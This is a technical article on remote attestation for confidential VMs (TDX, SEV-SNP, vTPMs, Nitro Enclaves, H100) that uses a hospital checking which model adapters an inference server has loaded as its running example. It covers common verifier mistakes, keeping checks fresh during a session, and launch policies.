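The platform's event log agreed with the captured commands for the measurements it contained, but it lacked IMA's records for PCR 10 and those of systemd's ordinary programs for PCRs 11 and 15. IMA keeps its records in its own file. Systemd has written its records to `/run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log` since version 255, and only to the system journal before that. These findings come from systems with the relevant features turned on, mainly Fedora, and the 1,000 boots of the basic NixOS setup don't measure how common these omissions are.

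A verifier that has only the platform log can't reproduce the values of PCR 10 and PCR 11. The log has no entries for PCR 10, although the quote covers hundreds of measurements. PCR 11 is more confusing on Fedora 43 because its events are split between two logs. The program that starts the kernel measures into this register first, and those entries are in the platform log. systemd then extends the same register and logs the events in its own file. Replaying the platform log therefore gives a correct intermediate value, and the verifier has to continue from there with systemd's file.

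Documentation isn't a reliable guide to which registers to expect measurements in. systemd's boot program had measured the kernel command line into PCR 8 since 2016, but the manual didn't mention this until version 248, in 2021. On Fedora 43, the researchers didn't see a measurement in PCR 12 that they expected from the manual.

An operator could run its own VM image under TPMSpy before offering the service and give the hospital a list of the log files that record the measurements behind each register's value. TPMSpy covers only TPMs, so on TDX the operator would have to compile the list by hand.

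### Mistakes in verifiers

Most of the following mistakes leave the replay intact, so a test with an honest log won't reveal them.

#### Reading fields that the digest doesn't cover

A dstack log entry contains an event's name, payload and digest. If a verifier replayed the logged digests without recomputing them, then read the payloads to learn what loaded, an intruder could replace the payload in C's event with B's and leave the digest unchanged. Replay would still succeed, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that B had loaded.

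The verifier has to recompute each event's digest from the event's contents. *shade-attestation*, Shade Agent Framework's library for checking evidence from dstack, does this for every RTMR3 event before using its digest in the replay. It hashes the event type as four bytes in the processor's native order, which on an Intel machine gives 01 00 00 08. The published formula writes the type as 0x08000001, so a verifier that hashes the bytes in that written order will reject every genuine log.

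#### Accepting an event from the wrong register

Each dstack entry also has a register number, which the digest doesn't cover. Suppose a verifier checks RTMR0 to RTMR2 against fixed values, replays only the entries for RTMR3 and then searches the whole log for an approved `compose-hash`. An intruder can add a false `compose-hash` event labelled RTMR2, which the search will find even though the replay skipped it.

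The Shade library uses only RTMR3 entries in both the replay and the search. Intel's sample policy for Secure Boot similarly requires the right register, event type and value. Phala announced in February 2026 that dstack would stop supplying logs for RTMR0 to RTMR2. Verifiers don't need those logs if they have reference values for the registers. zkSecurity explains that a separate tool can compute these values on a machine without TDX.

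Different numbering conventions can cause the same mistake. dstack numbers RTMR3 as 3, while the log in Confidential Containers numbers it as 4. A verifier that applies dstack's convention to a Confidential Containers log will read RTMR2's events instead of RTMR3's.

#### Taking the first of two events

If a log contains two `compose-hash` events, a verifier that stops at the first match may approve one configuration and overlook the other. The Shade library rejects a log in which this event is missing or appears twice.

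That rule works for events that should happen only once per boot. Adapter loads are supposed to repeat, so a verifier that applied the rule to them would reject the service as soon as it loaded adapter A alongside B. For load events, the verifier has to collect every matching entry and check each one.

#### Ignoring unknown events

The Shade library replays all RTMR3 events but looks up only two by name, `compose-hash` and `key-provider`. If the running example used this library unchanged, the library would accept a correctly recorded load of C without comparing it with a list of approved adapters. This may be acceptable for a service whose configuration fixes everything it can load, but the verifier for a service that loads adapters on demand needs a rule for every type of event.

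#### Leaving a register unchecked

The verifier must also check that the quote covers the registers it relies on. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-0317*, early versions of the go-attestation library could accept a malformed quote that covered only some of the registers, or none. The library then checked the event log against register values the signature didn't cover, so a local attacker could invent events.

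A quote can also include a register that the verifier never compares with an expected value. GitLab's *GHSA-xrv8-2pf5-f3q7* (2025) describes a tool that calculates expected register values for machine images. The tool's developers added PCR 12 to its default checks because, without it, the person running the machine could change the kernel command line, which contains the hash that protects the root filesystem.

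#### Letting the log supply its own reference values

OSV's *CVE-2026-12681* (2026) reports a parsing error in go-attestation versions up to 0.6.0. Boot logs can contain lists of trusted hashes, and the parser failed to skip some vendor-specific bytes at the start of such a list. An attacker could place hashes in those bytes, and the verifier would trust them. The hospital should get its reference values for A and B from their owners, separately from the log.

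#### Measuring without judging

zkSecurity found a case in which the measurement worked and nobody used it. A dstack configuration can include a script that runs with full privileges before the containers start. `compose-hash` covers the script, but the key service in dstack's demonstration setup never checked that event. A malicious host could insert a script that steals the application's secrets, and the service would still release the long-term keys. The developers responded by extending the documentation.

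The audit also found that two configuration files from the host, `.sys-config.json` and `.user-config`, weren't measured into RTMR3, so a verifier couldn't have detected a change to them by replaying the log. The developers argued that measuring them was unnecessary.

A verifier's output can also lead users to mistake a correct replay for proof that the logged software is safe. In January 2026, a researcher reported that users could misunderstand `event_log_verified`, a field returned by dstack's verifier. The field meant that the digests replayed correctly, which can also be true of a log that lists malware. Phala clarified the documentation and deprecated a general `is_valid` result, so that developers have to assess the platform's security status explicitly. A hospital's verifier should likewise give separate results for the quote check, the replay and the assessment of the adapters.

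### What a match proves

If the quote is genuine and replaying the log produces the quote's RTMR3 value, then software in the VM extended RTMR3 with exactly the digests in the log, in the same order, after the host built the VM and before the registers were captured. This conclusion relies only on the quote's signature and the difficulty of finding SHA-384 collisions, so it holds even if an attacker supplied the log.

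What else a match proves depends on whether the hospital can trust the programs that write to the register and whether those programs measure every route into the server.

Even with an honest loader, the match doesn't show that B is harmless or that it is active now, because the server may have removed B from memory since recording it.

The match also provides no information about loads after the quote. This matters most for clients that keep a connection open.

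### When a new adapter loads during a session

Suppose the hospital checks a quote at 10:05, finds only B and A, and opens an encrypted connection to the service. At 10:30 the server loads C for another customer. At 10:31 the hospital sends more notes over the same connection. The 10:05 check was correct, but its result is now out of date, and the hospital can't tell this from the connection.

#### Tying the connection to the quote

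The hospital needs to know that its connection leads to the VM described in the quote. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, identifies a server by its public key. dstack puts a value derived from this key in the quote's 64-byte field and includes the quote and the event log in the server's certificate. According to zkSecurity, the client checks the certificate, the quote and the replay, and then compares the key with the value in the quote. Without this comparison, an attacker could copy a genuine quote into a certificate for a different key.

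This certificate reflects the VM's state only as of its quote, so a certificate from 09:55 doesn't cover B, which loaded at 10:00. Researchers raised the freshness of these certificates with Phala, which called it a design tradeoff. Phala argued that the proposed attack required stealing the key from inside the VM, in which case the remedy would be to revoke the VM's measurements. That answer is reasonable for an application that doesn't change after boot. But loading C changes the VM's contents, so a client relying on the old certificate is misled even if no one has stolen the key.

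The hospital can solve this by sending its own nonce. The server hashes the nonce and its public key together with SHA-512, and the result exactly fills the 64-byte field. The quote then covers the current register, the hospital's request and the key for this connection.

Another method is to record the key in the event log. *atlas-rs*, a client library for dstack, checks that the server's certificate matches the log before it replays the registers. Each later quote covers the key and every load since, as long as untrusted programs can't record keys of their own.

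#### When to attest again

The hospital could repeat the check at a fixed interval, such as every minute. If C loads at a random moment, the hospital then keeps sending notes for 30 seconds on average, and for up to a minute plus the time the check takes. Checking before every request leaves a much shorter gap, but C can still load after the quote and before the notes arrive.

The hospital can check whether this happened by getting a second quote after the answer. If RTMR3 is 62 both before the request and after the answer, on the same connection, the loader recorded nothing in between, because the register can't return to an earlier value. If it has changed to 95, the hospital fetches the new entry, finds C and discards the answer. The hospital can't take back the notes it sent, so this method protects the answers better than the patients' privacy.

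To prevent the exposure, the server has to act before C comes into use. There are at least two ways to do this:

- **Close the connections.** The loader extends the register, the server closes every open connection, and only then does C become available. Clients reconnect and check a new quote. This works well for a service that loads an adapter a few times a day, but not for one that loads an adapter every second.
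- **Send the expected value.** The hospital includes the value 62 with each request, and the server refuses the request if RTMR3 has changed. The server must also delay new loads until it has finished the request. This adds only 48 bytes and needs no new quote, but loads may have to wait for long answers.

Both depend on server code that the hospital has accepted through the boot measurements. A hospital that doesn't trust the server to close a connection has to rely on its own repeated checks.

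#### Tying a key to the register

An operator can also make a key unusable when the register changes. A TPM can hold the server's TLS key and sign with it only while a chosen PCR has an approved value. Once C loads, the server can no longer prove its identity to new clients. Existing connections continue because their encryption keys are already in the server's memory. Since the adapters can load in any order, someone would have to approve each new register value as it appeared.

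On TDX, a key service outside the VM can do part of this job. For the running example, the service could issue certificates that expire after ten minutes and replay the latest log before each renewal. If the log contains C, the service refuses to renew, and the server can't accept new connections once its current certificate expires. Clients would still have to limit how long they keep a connection open. dstack's key service isn't enough by itself, because it releases its keys during startup, before any adapter loads, and the VM keeps them afterwards.

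## Platforms without runtime registers

AMD SEV-SNP signs a single launch measurement and has no register that software in the VM can extend. If the operator moves the running example from an Intel server to an AMD one, the loader can still hash adapter B and write a load event, but it has no hardware register in which to record the event's digest. The operator can build a register in software, or set a rule at launch that limits what the VM may ever load.

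### What the hardware signs

AMD calls its quote an attestation report. The firmware specification from AMD defines these fields, which the substitutes below rely on:

| Field | Size | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| `MEASUREMENT` | 48 bytes | The security processor, at launch |
| `HOST_DATA` | 32 bytes | The hypervisor, at launch |
| `REPORT_DATA` | 64 bytes | Software in the VM, with each request |
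| `VMPL` | 4 bytes | Software in the VM, which can't claim more privilege than it has |
| `REPORT_ID` | 32 bytes | The firmware, once for each VM |

A running VM can request a report or a key from the firmware, but no request changes `MEASUREMENT`. According to Google Cloud, the value on its machines covers the virtual firmware and the starting state of every virtual CPU. A VM with eight virtual CPUs therefore has a different measurement from one with four, but loading B does not change the measurement of either.

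AWS Nitro Enclaves, which run beside a customer's ordinary server, do have runtime registers. Programs in the enclave can read and change registers through AWS's *Nitro Secure Module library*, and 16 registers are available to customers. AWS also lists six standard measurements for an enclave, starting with PCR0, a hash of the enclave's image file. A device called the Nitro Secure Module supplies the signed attestation document.

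The attestation document lists only registers that software has locked, and nobody can extend a locked register, so a loader can't keep one growing register and show it to the hospital after each load. It could extend a free register with B's event, lock it and use the next register for A. This works well for three adapters, but the registers run out after 16 events. The hospital also has to trust Amazon as both the hardware maker and the cloud provider. For this reason, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) excluded Nitro Enclaves from *SoK*, a study of whom customers have to trust on the three largest public clouds.

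An NVIDIA H100 in confidential-computing mode also signs a report. The report identifies the GPU and covers its firmware and security settings, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. The report doesn't cover the weights in GPU memory, so two GPUs holding different adapters can produce the same measurements. The hospital can learn about B only from the VM, where the loader hashes the weights before copying them to the GPU.

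The hospital still needs the GPU's report because the weights leave the VM's memory. Secret Network, which offers confidential VMs, links the two reports by putting the GPU report's nonce into `REPORT_DATA`, along with the fingerprint of the VM's TLS certificate.

| Platform | Covered from the start | What software can extend later | How to record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Initial VM contents | Four RTMRs | Extend RTMR3 |
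| Arm CCA | Initial VM contents | Four extensible measurements | Extend one of them |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial VM contents | Nothing | Add a substitute |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Six standard measurements | 16 registers | Extend a free register, then lock it |
| NVIDIA H100 | GPU firmware and settings | Nothing | Measure B in the VM before copying it |

### A vTPM at a higher privilege level

A register must be protected from both the host and the software whose history it records. The EuroProofNet slides *An ephemeral virtual TPM device to allow Remote Runtime Attestation* rule out two places for a vTPM for this reason. The software under examination could alter a vTPM in the guest, while a vTPM in the host would depend on the party that a confidential VM is supposed to exclude. SEV-SNP's privilege levels allow a third place, inside the VM's encrypted memory but inaccessible to the guest kernel.

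In *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023), Narayanan, Almási and colleagues built a vTPM that runs in the SVSM at VMPL0. The "e" in "e-vTPM" stands for ephemeral, because the vTPM creates new keys at every boot and saves nothing when the VM stops.

#### From AMD's key to the vTPM's key

A physical TPM comes with a manufacturer's certificate for its endorsement key, the key that identifies it. A vTPM that has just created its own key has no such certificate, so the researchers used AMD's report instead:

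1. The host loads the SVSM, with the vTPM inside it, and the launch measurement covers both.
2. The vTPM creates an endorsement key from the processor's random numbers.
3. It requests an attestation report with a hash of the public half of this key in `REPORT_DATA`.
4. It stores the report in the place where a physical TPM keeps its certificate.
5. The verifier checks AMD's signature, the launch measurement and the `VMPL` field, and compares the hash with the endorsement key.
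6. The verifier sends an encrypted secret that only this vTPM can recover, to confirm that the key that signs its quotes belongs to it.

From then on, the hospital can treat the vTPM's quotes like those of any other TPM. AMD's report was generated at boot, but each quote contains the hospital's nonce, so the register values are current.

The checks in step 5 protect against different attacks:

- An intruder with root access starts a second software TPM and feeds it a false history. Its endorsement key doesn't match the hash in the report.
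- The intruder requests a genuine report for the false key. That report shows the guest's privilege level, since only the SVSM can obtain one for VMPL0. Asad and colleagues explain that the SVSM erases the key for VMPL0 requests from the memory page where the guest might find it.
- The intruder substitutes a report from another VM or an earlier boot. The hash in it belongs to a different endorsement key.
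- The host boots the VM without an SVSM, so the guest kernel itself runs at VMPL0. The launch measurement is then different.

No check protects against predictable random numbers. An attacker who can guess the vTPM's starting values can recreate its keys and sign false quotes. Some AMD processors once had a bug that made the random-number instruction return a constant. Narayanan and colleagues suggest mixing in a second source of randomness, such as a secret key from the security processor.

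The host decides when each privilege level runs, so it could return control to the guest without running the SVSM. The loader would then treat a register as extended when it wasn't. Asad and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the guest sets a flag in encrypted memory before the call and the SVSM clears it afterwards. If the flag is still set, the guest has to repeat the call. The host can still delay B indefinitely by never running the SVSM, but it can't get B loaded without a record.

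#### What the prototype measured

Narayanan and colleagues ran each TPM command 3,000 times on an AMD server and repeated the test three times. They compared their vTPM with a physical TPM chip and with a vTPM that the virtual machine program QEMU provides from the host.

| Operation | QEMU vTPM, relative to the e-vTPM | Physical TPM, relative to the e-vTPM | Physical TPM, time |
|---|---|---|---|
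| Read the registers | 5× | 9,000× | 30 ms |
| Extend a register | 1.8× | 3,900× | 9.4 ms |
| Produce a quote | 5× | About 25,000× | 262 ms |

By these ratios, extending a register took the e-vTPM about 2.4 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to hash an adapter. The e-vTPM is faster than QEMU's vTPM because requests to QEMU's pass through a separate program on the host.

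Existing tools need few changes to work with this vTPM. Keylime, used as the verifier, needed changes only to the part that checks a TPM's identity. IMA can extend the vTPM as it would any other.

The vTPM adds a lot of code at the most privileged level. The researchers wrote about 1,500 lines and included a C library, a cryptography library and Microsoft's reference TPM, assuming that the last two had no bugs. A flaw in the code that handles TPM commands could let the guest kernel take over the SVSM and rewrite the registers.

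#### What is available in 2026

Linux has included a driver for this kind of vTPM since version 6.16 (Torvalds, *Merge tag 'x86_sev_for_v6.16_rc1'*), and Garzarella of Red Hat prepared a version of the driver for CentOS Stream 9. COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source SVSM, includes a vTPM that still creates new keys at every boot. The project also has some code for TDX, where a vTPM in protected memory would give IMA a register to extend.

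Finding a host that will run a custom SVSM is harder. Wilke and Scopelliti (2024), in *SNPGuard*, a set of tools for checking SEV-SNP machines, reported that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud didn't let customers install their own guest firmware. Eisoldt and colleagues found the same restriction a year later. An operator that wants to choose its own SVSM therefore needs its own servers or a provider that allows custom guest firmware.

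If the operator has such a host, the loader extends the vTPM with B's load event at 10:00. At 10:05 the hospital replays the log against the quote and learns that software in the VM recorded B. An intruder who takes over the guest kernel at 10:10 can add false events or stop recording new ones, but can't remove B's event.

Every PCR on a standard TPM is either already in use or can be reset. But this TPM is software, so the operator can build a version that does not allow PCR 23 to be reset, and the hospital can tell from the launch measurement which version is running.

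### vTPMs that cloud providers run

Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all offer vTPMs with their confidential VMs, and the Linux software in the VM can use them in the same way. Eisoldt and colleagues looked at who controls each one on SEV-SNP:

| Provider | Where the vTPM runs | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Inside the VM, in a privileged layer from Microsoft | That layer, whose source code was closed |
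| AWS | Outside the VM | The hypervisor |
| Google Cloud | Undocumented, so the researchers assumed outside the VM | Google |

Azure's design resembles the e-vTPM. The vTPM is in the VM's protected memory, and a hash in AMD's report covers the key that signs the vTPM's quotes. But the hospital can't reproduce the launch measurement from source code, so it has to compare the measurement with Microsoft's value and trust Microsoft's description of what the software does. The signing key also persists across boots, and the researchers couldn't determine how Azure generates it. If the key has ever leaked, someone could use it to sign false quotes while it remains valid.

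The researchers also criticised Azure for storing AMD's report at boot, because a customer can't add a nonce to it. This matters less for a record of adapters, because the hospital can put its nonce in the vTPM's quote. The closed code is the bigger problem. Microsoft had published an open-source version of this layer, OpenHCL, but wasn't using it in its cloud service when the study appeared.

AWS was the only provider in the study whose SEV-SNP firmware customers could rebuild and compare with the launch measurement, but its vTPM, NitroTPM, belongs to the hypervisor. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, PCR0 and PCR1 contain constants so that AWS can safely update its early boot code. Google's vTPM also leaves the firmware's contents out of PCR0. Google Cloud describes vTPM measurements as attested by software, unlike those in AMD's report.

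Eisoldt and colleagues concluded that all the services they studied require trusting the provider. That is a serious problem if the provider is the suspected attacker, because a host that controls the vTPM can sign any register value. It matters less if the hospital trusts the cloud company but distrusts the AI company renting the VM. An intruder with root access in the VM can't rewrite a vTPM that runs outside it, so the hospital learns that software in the VM recorded B if the cloud company is honest.

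### A register in ordinary memory

The loader can avoid the vTPM altogether and keep a register value R in its own memory. It starts from zero, applies the extend rule to each load event and puts the result in AMD's report when the hospital asks for one. `REPORT_DATA` has only 64 bytes and also has to cover the nonce and the connection's public key, so the loader hashes the three together:

REPORT_DATA = SHA512(nonce || SHA384(public key) || R)

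All three parts have fixed lengths, so nobody can move bytes from one part to another. The loader sends R and the log separately. The hospital then recomputes the hash and replays the log.

The host can't forge this value. It can request a report about the VM, but AMD's firmware then fills `REPORT_DATA` with zeros and sets the `VMPL` field to a number that no guest request can produce.

#### How an intruder rewrites the history

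The weakness is inside the VM. AMD's firmware doesn't interpret `REPORT_DATA` and signs whatever 64 bytes it receives.

Under the toy rule from earlier, loading B (digest 41) changes the register from 00 to 32. The server then loads a plugin with digest 25. Joining 32 and 25 gives 3,225, whose square leaves a remainder of 91, so the register becomes 91. The loader recorded the plugin before running it, as the rules require.

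The plugin contains an exploit that takes over the loader, deletes the plugin's entry from the log and writes 32 back into the register. The hospital's next report is genuine and contains the new nonce, and the log, which now lists only B, replays to 32. The hospital therefore concludes that the VM never loaded a plugin.

Recording an artifact before it runs helps only if the artifact can't alter the record afterwards. On TDX, even if the same plugin took over the whole guest kernel, it couldn't return RTMR3 to its earlier value, because the TDX module holds the register and offers only the extend operation.

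In this setting, the extend rule gives the hospital almost no more assurance than if the loader put a hash of the whole log in `REPORT_DATA`, because both methods depend on the loader still being honest when it requests the report.

That may be enough for adapter B alone. B contains numbers, and if the operator allows no plugins and the loader accepts only safe file formats, nothing that arrives after boot is supposed to run as code. The hospital then relies on the software it accepted at boot to report correctly whether it loaded B. If an attacker has exploited that software since boot, the hospital can't trust its reports, even about loads that took place before the attack.

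#### Keeping a copy outside the VM

An archive that the hospital runs outside the VM can protect the older entries. The loader sends each new event and a report to the archive, and waits for confirmation before using the artifact. The archive keeps a separate history for each `REPORT_ID`, which stays the same for the VM's lifetime, and rejects any log that doesn't continue the one it already has. In the example above, the archive would have received the plugin's entry before the plugin could run.

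This replaces the missing hardware register with a remote one, but no adapter can load while the archive is unreachable. A hospital that instead checks the service every ten minutes and saves the result gets weaker protection. An intruder can rewrite only the entries made since the last check, but that is enough to hide a plugin that loaded five minutes ago.

The operator could also move the register into the SVSM without adding a full TPM. That would need much less privileged code than the e-vTPM, but IMA and existing verifiers wouldn't support it.

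### A policy fixed at launch

A service can also use a launch policy instead of a runtime record. The operator lists in the policy what the VM may load, and the hardware includes the policy's hash in every attestation report. The hospital then checks what the VM was allowed to load rather than what it actually loaded.

Eisoldt and colleagues describe Parma, the research design behind Azure's confidential containers, as using a policy that lists the dm-verity hashes of the container images, the permitted commands and the environment variables. The hypervisor puts the policy's hash in `HOST_DATA` and passes the policy to the VM. An agent in the VM hashes the policy, compares the result with `HOST_DATA` and refuses any container that the policy doesn't allow.

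The hospital doesn't trust the hypervisor, but the hypervisor can safely set `HOST_DATA` because the value appears in the report. If the hypervisor supplies a looser policy with that policy's hash, the hospital sees an unapproved hash in the report and refuses the service. If it supplies the looser policy with the approved hash, the agent finds that the two don't match and stops.

The hospital must also check the launch measurement, because a different agent could ignore the policy. This check is weak on Azure. Eisoldt and colleagues found that the agent is part of a closed-source VM image, so customers can't inspect it and have to trust Microsoft to enforce the policy.

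If the policy lists A, B and C, the hospital learns that B can load but not whether it did, just as with a list in the boot image.

#### Where the digest goes

On TDX, the operator can use the 48-byte `MRCONFIGID` field. Phala describes two layouts for dstack, each with a version byte, a 32-byte hash and 15 zero bytes. The hash covers the application's configuration in version 1, and version 2 adds the application's identity and the service that supplies its keys.

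For version 2, Phala's guide specifies the hash function Keccak-256, but its sample code calls SHA3-256, which pads its input differently and produces a different hash. A hospital that copies the sample will reject a VM whose field contains a Keccak-256 hash. Images older than dstack 0.5.2 leave the whole field at zero, so the hospital has to replay RTMR3 for those.

The policy can instead be part of the launch measurement. Wilke and Scopelliti's tools put the dm-verity root hash of the VM's main disk in the kernel command line, which the measurement covers. The disk is read-only, and writable directories are kept in memory. If the adapters are on that disk, changing one byte of B changes the launch measurement. Secret Network's VMs include the text of the Docker Compose file in the measurement.

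A separate field is easier to manage because the launch measurement then stays the same for every policy. The hospital can keep one reference value for the software and another for the list of adapters.

AMD's firmware also mixes `HOST_DATA` into every key it derives for the VM. If an attacker starts the same image under a looser policy, that VM gets different keys and can't decrypt data that the original VM encrypted with its own keys.

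#### The case for a launch policy

The hospital makes one comparison and needs no event log, so a missing entry or two entries in the wrong order can't cause a failure. The reference value is also the same for every VM with that configuration.

A launch policy, unlike a log, also covers artifacts loaded after the quote. If the policy allows only A and B, the loader always refuses C, and the hospital can keep its connection open without checking again.

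The policy's hash also reveals less about other customers than a log does. A log shows which adapters the VM loaded, and perhaps when, while the hash is the same whether or not anyone used them.

This depends on the loader enforcing the policy for the VM's whole lifetime. An intruder who takes over the loader can load C, and the next report will still contain the approved hash. A log can also omit loads made after the takeover, but a log in a protected register would at least keep the entry for whatever caused the takeover.

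#### The case against

A fixed list doesn't suit a service whose customers bring their own adapters. `HOST_DATA` and `MRCONFIGID` can't change after launch, so every new adapter needs a new VM. If customers add ten adapters a day, the service has to load and hash its base model ten more times. For the 140-gigabyte model from earlier, hashing alone would take more than 15 minutes a day.

As with a signed manifest, every customer has to accept every adapter on the list, including another hospital's private one. The operator can avoid this by giving each customer a separate VM, but then each VM needs its own copy of the base model.

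The policy also does not help an investigation if B turns out to be dangerous, because it shows only that the VM was allowed to load B. A log can at least show whether B had loaded by the time of a given quote.

#### Signed adapters under a launch policy

The operator can keep the launch check and still accept new adapters by listing trusted signers instead of digests. An illustrative policy, with shortened digests, would be:

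```
{"v":1,"base":"sha384:7f3a…",
 "adapter_signers":["sha384:a90e…"],
 "max_scale":"2","plugins":"none"}
```

The SHA-256 digest of this text fits in `HOST_DATA`, and its SHA-384 digest fits in `MRCONFIGID`. When B arrives, the loader checks B's signature against the listed key, checks the base model and the scale, and loads the same bytes it checked.

Like the hash of a load event, the signature should cover B's weights, configuration, scale and base model. It should also cover a version number.

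SEV-SNP offers a similar arrangement for the VM itself. Asad and colleagues describe the identity block, in which the VM's owner signs the expected launch measurement. The security processor does not start the VM if the measurement or the signature is wrong, and later reports contain a hash of the signing key. A verifier can then accept the key instead of keeping a reference value for every image. None of the SEV-SNP services that Eisoldt and colleagues studied let customers supply an identity block.

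If someone steals the adapter key or tricks the owner into signing C, every VM whose policy trusts that key will accept C. Old versions also still have valid signatures. The loader can reject any version older than the latest it has loaded, but a restart erases that record from both the ephemeral vTPM and the VM's memory. After each restart, the loader should therefore send B's owner a nonce and get back a signed list of current versions. An expiry date is less reliable because the VM may depend on the host for the time.

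From the launch policy alone, the hospital learns that the VM can load only adapters signed by an approved owner. It can't tell whether B has loaded, or which version. For that, the operator has to record a load event for each signed adapter, in RTMR3 on TDX or in a vTPM at VMPL0 on SEV-SNP. The hospital can then use the policy to decide whether to connect, and the log to identify VMs that loaded an adapter its owner later withdraws.
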